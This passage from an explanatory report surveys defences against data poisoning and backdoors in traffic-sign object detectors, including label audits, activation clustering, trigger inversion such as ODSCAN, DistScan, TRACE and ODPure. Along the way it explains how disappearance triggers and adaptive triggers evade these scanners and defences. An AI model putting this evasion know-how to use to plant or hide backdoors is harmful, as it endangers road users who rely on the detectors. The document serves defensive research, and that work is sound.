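In the earlier example, 100,000 street images contain 1,000 stop signs, 200 of which carry a trigger and have had their boxes removed. If the second detector finds 95% of all stop signs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the images, the list will hold about 190 of the attacker's omissions and 1,000 false alarms. A person who spends ten seconds on each entry can check the list in a little over three hours. Hapuarachchi and colleagues consider it unfeasible to inspect every training image by hand, and the second detector makes that unnecessary.

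The second detector needs to have been trained on different images, because one trained on the same images would also learn to ignore the marked signs and so would not reveal the missing labels. For stop signs, a team with one data supplier can download a detector trained on COCO, which has a stop-sign class. Most other road signs have no class in COCO, so a person would have to search the images afresh, as Mapillary's second annotator did for about a tenth of its fully labelled images.

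The 95% is an assumption, since none of the poisoning studies described so far measured how many planted omissions an audit catches. An audit that looks only for missing boxes would also overlook the shrunken boxes in ShrinkBox, and it would find nothing if the attacker changed the images or the street and left the labels correct.

### Separating poisoned examples statistically

A second kind of search examines how a trained model processes each example, not whether the label is correct. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training image through it, and records the outputs of one of its last layers. A model with a backdoor tends to process marked images differently from ordinary ones, because it responds to the trigger rather than the object. The marked images should form a separate cluster, which the developer can delete before training again.

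In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still works when a developer starts from pretrained weights and trains only the last few layers, as people with little computing power often do. They poisoned 20% of the images in one class of CIFAR-10 and tried six published detection methods. After each one, they removed the flagged images, retrained and measured how well the backdoor still worked. The table shows the results for a simple stamped trigger.

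| Method | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 92% |
| STRIP | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 6% | 76% |
| Spectral | 50% | 37% | 59% |
| SPECTRE | 22% | 38% | 75% |
| Confusion training | 0% | not reported | 92% |
| ASSET | 32% | 1% | 65% |

Activation clustering did best at finding the poison, but it found none with a second type of trigger. Even its best result would be of little use in the stop-sign example, where it would miss 56 of the 200 marked signs and flag about 5,600 clean images.

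The failure comes from how the model was trained. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained the whole network on the poisoned data, clean and poisoned images formed clearly separate groups, but when they trained only the last layers, the groups overlapped. The pretrained layers had not been trained on the trigger and stayed fixed, so they had not learned to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

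Some defences look for poisoned images by how fast the model learns them, on the theory that a trigger is easier to learn than a real object. Anti-Backdoor Learning picks out the training images with the lowest loss early in training, then makes the model unlearn them. On the German sign data, again with only the last layers trained, none of the 392 images in the lowest 1% were poisoned. Unlearning them cut the model's accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%, and the attack still worked 65% of the time.

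These experiments used image classifiers. The poisoned examples for a disappearance backdoor in a detector may be even harder to separate from clean ones. Activation clustering compares the examples within one labelled class, but a marked stop sign without a box counts as background, along with an enormous number of other regions that vary far more than stop signs do.

### An attack on every sign at once

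Hapuarachchi and colleagues report much better results on traffic signs against a different kind of poison. Their attack adds a faint pattern to the training images, a different one for each type of sign. The patterns make the images so easy to classify that the model hardly learns the signs themselves, so it fails on every type of sign in ordinary photographs, which lack the patterns. This attack has no hidden trigger, so any test on clean images exposes it.

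The strongest version of the attack cut accuracy on clean German signs from 99.90% to 10.6%, and on a Chinese dataset from 98.56% to 25.18%. To restore accuracy, the researchers trained on copies of the poisoned images in greyscale, with shifted colours or with inverted colours. These changes disrupt the attack's patterns but leave the signs readable. The researchers added one kind of copy at a time until the model did well enough on clean images. Accuracy rose to 96.05% on the German data and 98.08% on the Chinese data. Adversarial training reached 91.52% on the German data.

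They also trained a small separate network to label each image as clean or poisoned. It was right more than 99% of the time, even when people could barely see the pattern. But they trained it on 39,209 German sign images, half of them poisoned by the same attack. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker did has no such examples to train on, so the 99% accuracy is weak evidence that the method would find an unknown trigger.

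A second data source would help a great deal against this attack. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues left just 5% of the training images clean, accuracy stayed above 90%. That result may overstate the benefit, because the German dataset has 30 pictures of each physical sign. If the clean 5% was chosen at random, nearly four in five signs had at least one clean picture, whereas a real second supplier would have photographed different signs. Clean images also do little to weaken a backdoor.

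A developer could miss this attack if it tests the model on data from the supplier that provided the training data. If the supplier added the patterns to everything it delivered, the test images would have them too, and the model would seem to work.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A developer who has the model's weights can search for the trigger directly, a method called trigger inversion. A scanning program pastes a patch onto clean images and uses the model's gradients to adjust it repeatedly, trying to cause the kind of detection failure a backdoor would cause. If it finds a patch that works reliably, it reports the model as poisoned.

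A detector can fail in far more ways than a classifier. One common design, SSD, produces 8,732 candidate boxes per image and on COCO keeps about eight. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) made the search manageable with two observations. First, a trigger rarely has a consistent effect on a distant object, so the program only needs to try patches on and around the objects. Second, when an object disappears from the detector's output, its candidate box still exists but the detector scores it as background, so the program can treat the disappearance as a kind of misclassification.

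ODSCAN uses side effects of poisoning to estimate which classes the attacker chose. It then searches for a patch for each likely pair of classes and checks whether the patch causes the failure with high confidence. This last check matters because patches can also fool a clean detector, as the sticker attacks show. The method needs the model's weights and usually about 20 clean images per class.

ODSCAN's main tests come from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, in which teams had to tell clean models from poisoned ones. On 594 models from two rounds, 304 clean and 290 poisoned, ODSCAN classified 94% correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. In the harder round it scored 0.926 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The next best team scored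 0.763. A scan took about seven minutes.

A scanner with 94% accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when poisoned models are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred is poisoned and the scanner misclassifies 6% of both poisoned and clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about nine of the ten poisoned ones and 59 clean ones, so about six in seven flags would be false alarms. A carmaker with one model to check could investigate a flag, but a website that hosts thousands would need a second test.

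Trigger inversion can also fail when attackers train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that a scanner misses such a backdoor if it can't recover the trigger's precise form. ODSCAN tries only certain shapes so that it can get closer to the real trigger, which helps only if the real trigger's shape is among them.

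### Counting the boxes before the merge

A method published in August 2026 doesn't look for a trigger at all. A detector's candidate boxes, before the software merges duplicates, roughly reflect how common each class was in training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, found that planting a backdoor disturbs these proportions even on clean images. Their program, DistScan, works as follows:

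1. Run the detector on a small set of clean images and collect the candidate boxes, dropping only those with scores below 0.0005.
2. Work out each class's share of the boxes.
3. Compare these with each class's share of the labels in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and rises as they differ.
4. Flag the model if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

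The researchers trained 288 detectors, a quarter of them clean, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. In the poisoned ones, a single trigger disrupts detection across the whole scene, for instance by making every object vanish. They then added 360 models with other attacks and network designs, including BadDet's disappearance backdoor. The third method in the table, from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), checks for disagreement between the two stages of a two-stage detector, so among the first 288 models it applies only to Faster R-CNN.

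| Test pool | DistScan | ODSCAN | Stage comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 models, whole-scene attacks (accuracy) | 97.0% | 50% | 68.5% |
| 360 further models (mean ROC-AUC) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

ODSCAN scored 50%, the same as random guessing, by classifying every model as clean. It is designed to detect triggers that turn one class into another, but these attacks have no particular victim class. Its 94% score on the TrojAI models therefore holds for the kinds of backdoor it was built to find.

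DistScan's 97% is optimistic for two reasons. First, the researchers set each method's threshold to whatever gave the best accuracy on the models under test. A carmaker with one suspect model can't do that, although the researchers also tried setting the threshold from clean models alone. Second, they kept only backdoors that cut the detector's mAP from above 0.6 to below 0.05 whenever the trigger appeared. A backdoor that hides one marked stop sign would reduce mAP far less. The 0.87 on the further models is a better guide, though it averages several kinds of attack.

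The divergence is also less sensitive to changes in rare classes. Treating all other classes as one group, it is about 0.010 when a class with 20% of the labels gets only 10% of the candidate boxes, but about 0.0004 when a class with 1% of the labels gets 0.5%. Stop signs are rare in most driving data, so ordinary differences between clean models could mask a backdoor that halved their share. A developer could instead track the stop-sign share alone, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that disappearance attacks lower the count for the classes they hide.

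DistScan also relies on the training data's class counts. If the supplier provides them, they may already leave out the labels it deleted.

### Repairing a poisoned model

A developer who finds a backdoor can discard the model or try to remove the backdoor, usually by fine-tuning on clean images. In *BadDet* (2022), Chan and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on another clean dataset did not remove the backdoors they had planted.

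Dunnett and colleagues found that the BadDet+ backdoor usually survived both ordinary fine-tuning on 50 or 100 clean images and a version that favours weights that still perform well after small changes. They knew of no repair method that works across detector designs, and they did not test pruning, which deletes suspicious parts of a network.

Fine-tuning on images of marked signs with correct bounding boxes should work better than fine-tuning on clean images, but the developer would need to know the trigger to make the marked images.

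### Checking what the camera sees

A carmaker that can't remove a backdoor from its model could still try to detect the trigger while the car is driving. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which needs neither the model's weights nor its training data. Both of its tests run the object detector on many altered copies of an image.

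The first test blends different backgrounds into the image. A detector's confidence in a real object changes with the background, while its confidence in a trigger that it mistakes for an object hardly changes. This test can't find hidden objects, because they have no box and so no confidence score. The second test therefore adds other objects to the image. A trigger that hides objects also suppresses detections around it, so detections change more in a poisoned image than in a clean one. Across three datasets and seven attacks, the researchers report a 30% improvement in ROC-AUC over earlier defences.

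Stop signs are difficult for TRACE because their shape and colour are so uniform that detectors recognise them confidently against any background, much as they do a trigger. To avoid flagging every stop sign, TRACE compares each suspicious object with a reference picture of its class and rules out those that match.

The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. In one demonstration, Zhang, Wang and colleagues blended 50 backgrounds into an image. A car that did this for 20 frames a second would have to run its detector 1,000 times a second for the first test alone. When TRACE flags a frame, the flag indicates that something is wrong but not that there is a stop sign ahead.

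*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, September 2026) tries to recover a sign that a trigger has hidden from the detector. The software makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. An image-restoration model repairs each copy, and the detector runs on all of them. The software keeps an object if detections from about ten or more copies match. Real objects survive most kinds of damage, whereas a trigger tends to survive only some, so a hidden sign should reappear in enough copies to be kept.

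The table shows how often a disappearance backdoor worked before and after applying ODPure. The last two columns use triggers the researchers chose to exploit weaknesses in their own defence.

| Detector and test images | Standard trigger | First adapted trigger | Second adapted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 96.5% → 20.8% | 98.5% → 35.1% | 71.1% → 44.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 69.3% → 18.9% | 57.7% → 17.8% | 49.9% → 24.4% |
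| YOLOv5, COCO | 99.9% → 25.4% | 99.5% → 26.2% | 96.1% → 56.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 81.7% → 28.0% | 76.1% → 21.3% | 86.6% → 38.5% |

ODPure barely reduced ordinary accuracy and sometimes improved it. Against the standard trigger, it stopped every attempt to create a false object, but roughly a fifth to a quarter of the object disappearances still occurred. An attacker who knows about the defence can succeed considerably more often.

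ODPure is too slow to run in a moving car. It takes about 15 seconds per image on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and a car at 30 mph covers 200 metres in that time. Zeng, Duan and colleagues hope to cut the number of restoration steps tenfold. Even if that made the whole process ten times faster, the car would travel 20 metres per image, more than the 13 metres it needs to stop. They suggest using the method now for offline safety audits and for cleaning datasets. One such card would need about 17 days to process 100,000 images, which would be easy for a carmaker to manage. Signs that the detector finds only in the cleaned copies would be worth checking by hand.

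### What a small trusted dataset adds

Nearly all of these methods need some data that the attacker hasn't touched. ODSCAN uses about 20 images per class, and DistScan uses 10 objects per class for Faster R-CNN. Hapuarachchi and colleagues need clean images to tell when their repair has worked. But confusion training and ASSET each had 1,000 clean images in the CIFAR-10 test and still left the backdoor working.

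A team with a single source may have no clean set. It can hold back part of the supplier's delivery, but whoever tainted the delivery may have tainted that part too. For this reason, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues assume that the developer has no clean data to start from. Their defence, T-Core, searches the suspect dataset for clean examples instead of poisoned ones. It keeps an image only if, in several layers of the network, the image stays within the largest group of its class and close to the same neighbours. From these few images it gradually builds a larger clean set. They report that none of 14 existing defences matched it in tests on five image collections, including the German signs. The method assumes that most images in each class are clean and, like clustering, has difficulty with signs that have lost their labels.

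Clean images of stop signs are easy to collect. An engineer can photograph and label 20 signs in an afternoon, and 50 or 100 within a few days. Covering all 400 of Mapillary's sign classes at 20 photographs each would take 8,000 photographs, and some of the signs are hard to find. The stop-sign photographs would be a second data source, far too small to train a detector on. However, a scanner such as ODSCAN could use them as its clean images. Testing the detector on them would not reveal a backdoor, but it would reveal a supplier's poison that had spoiled recognition of every sign.
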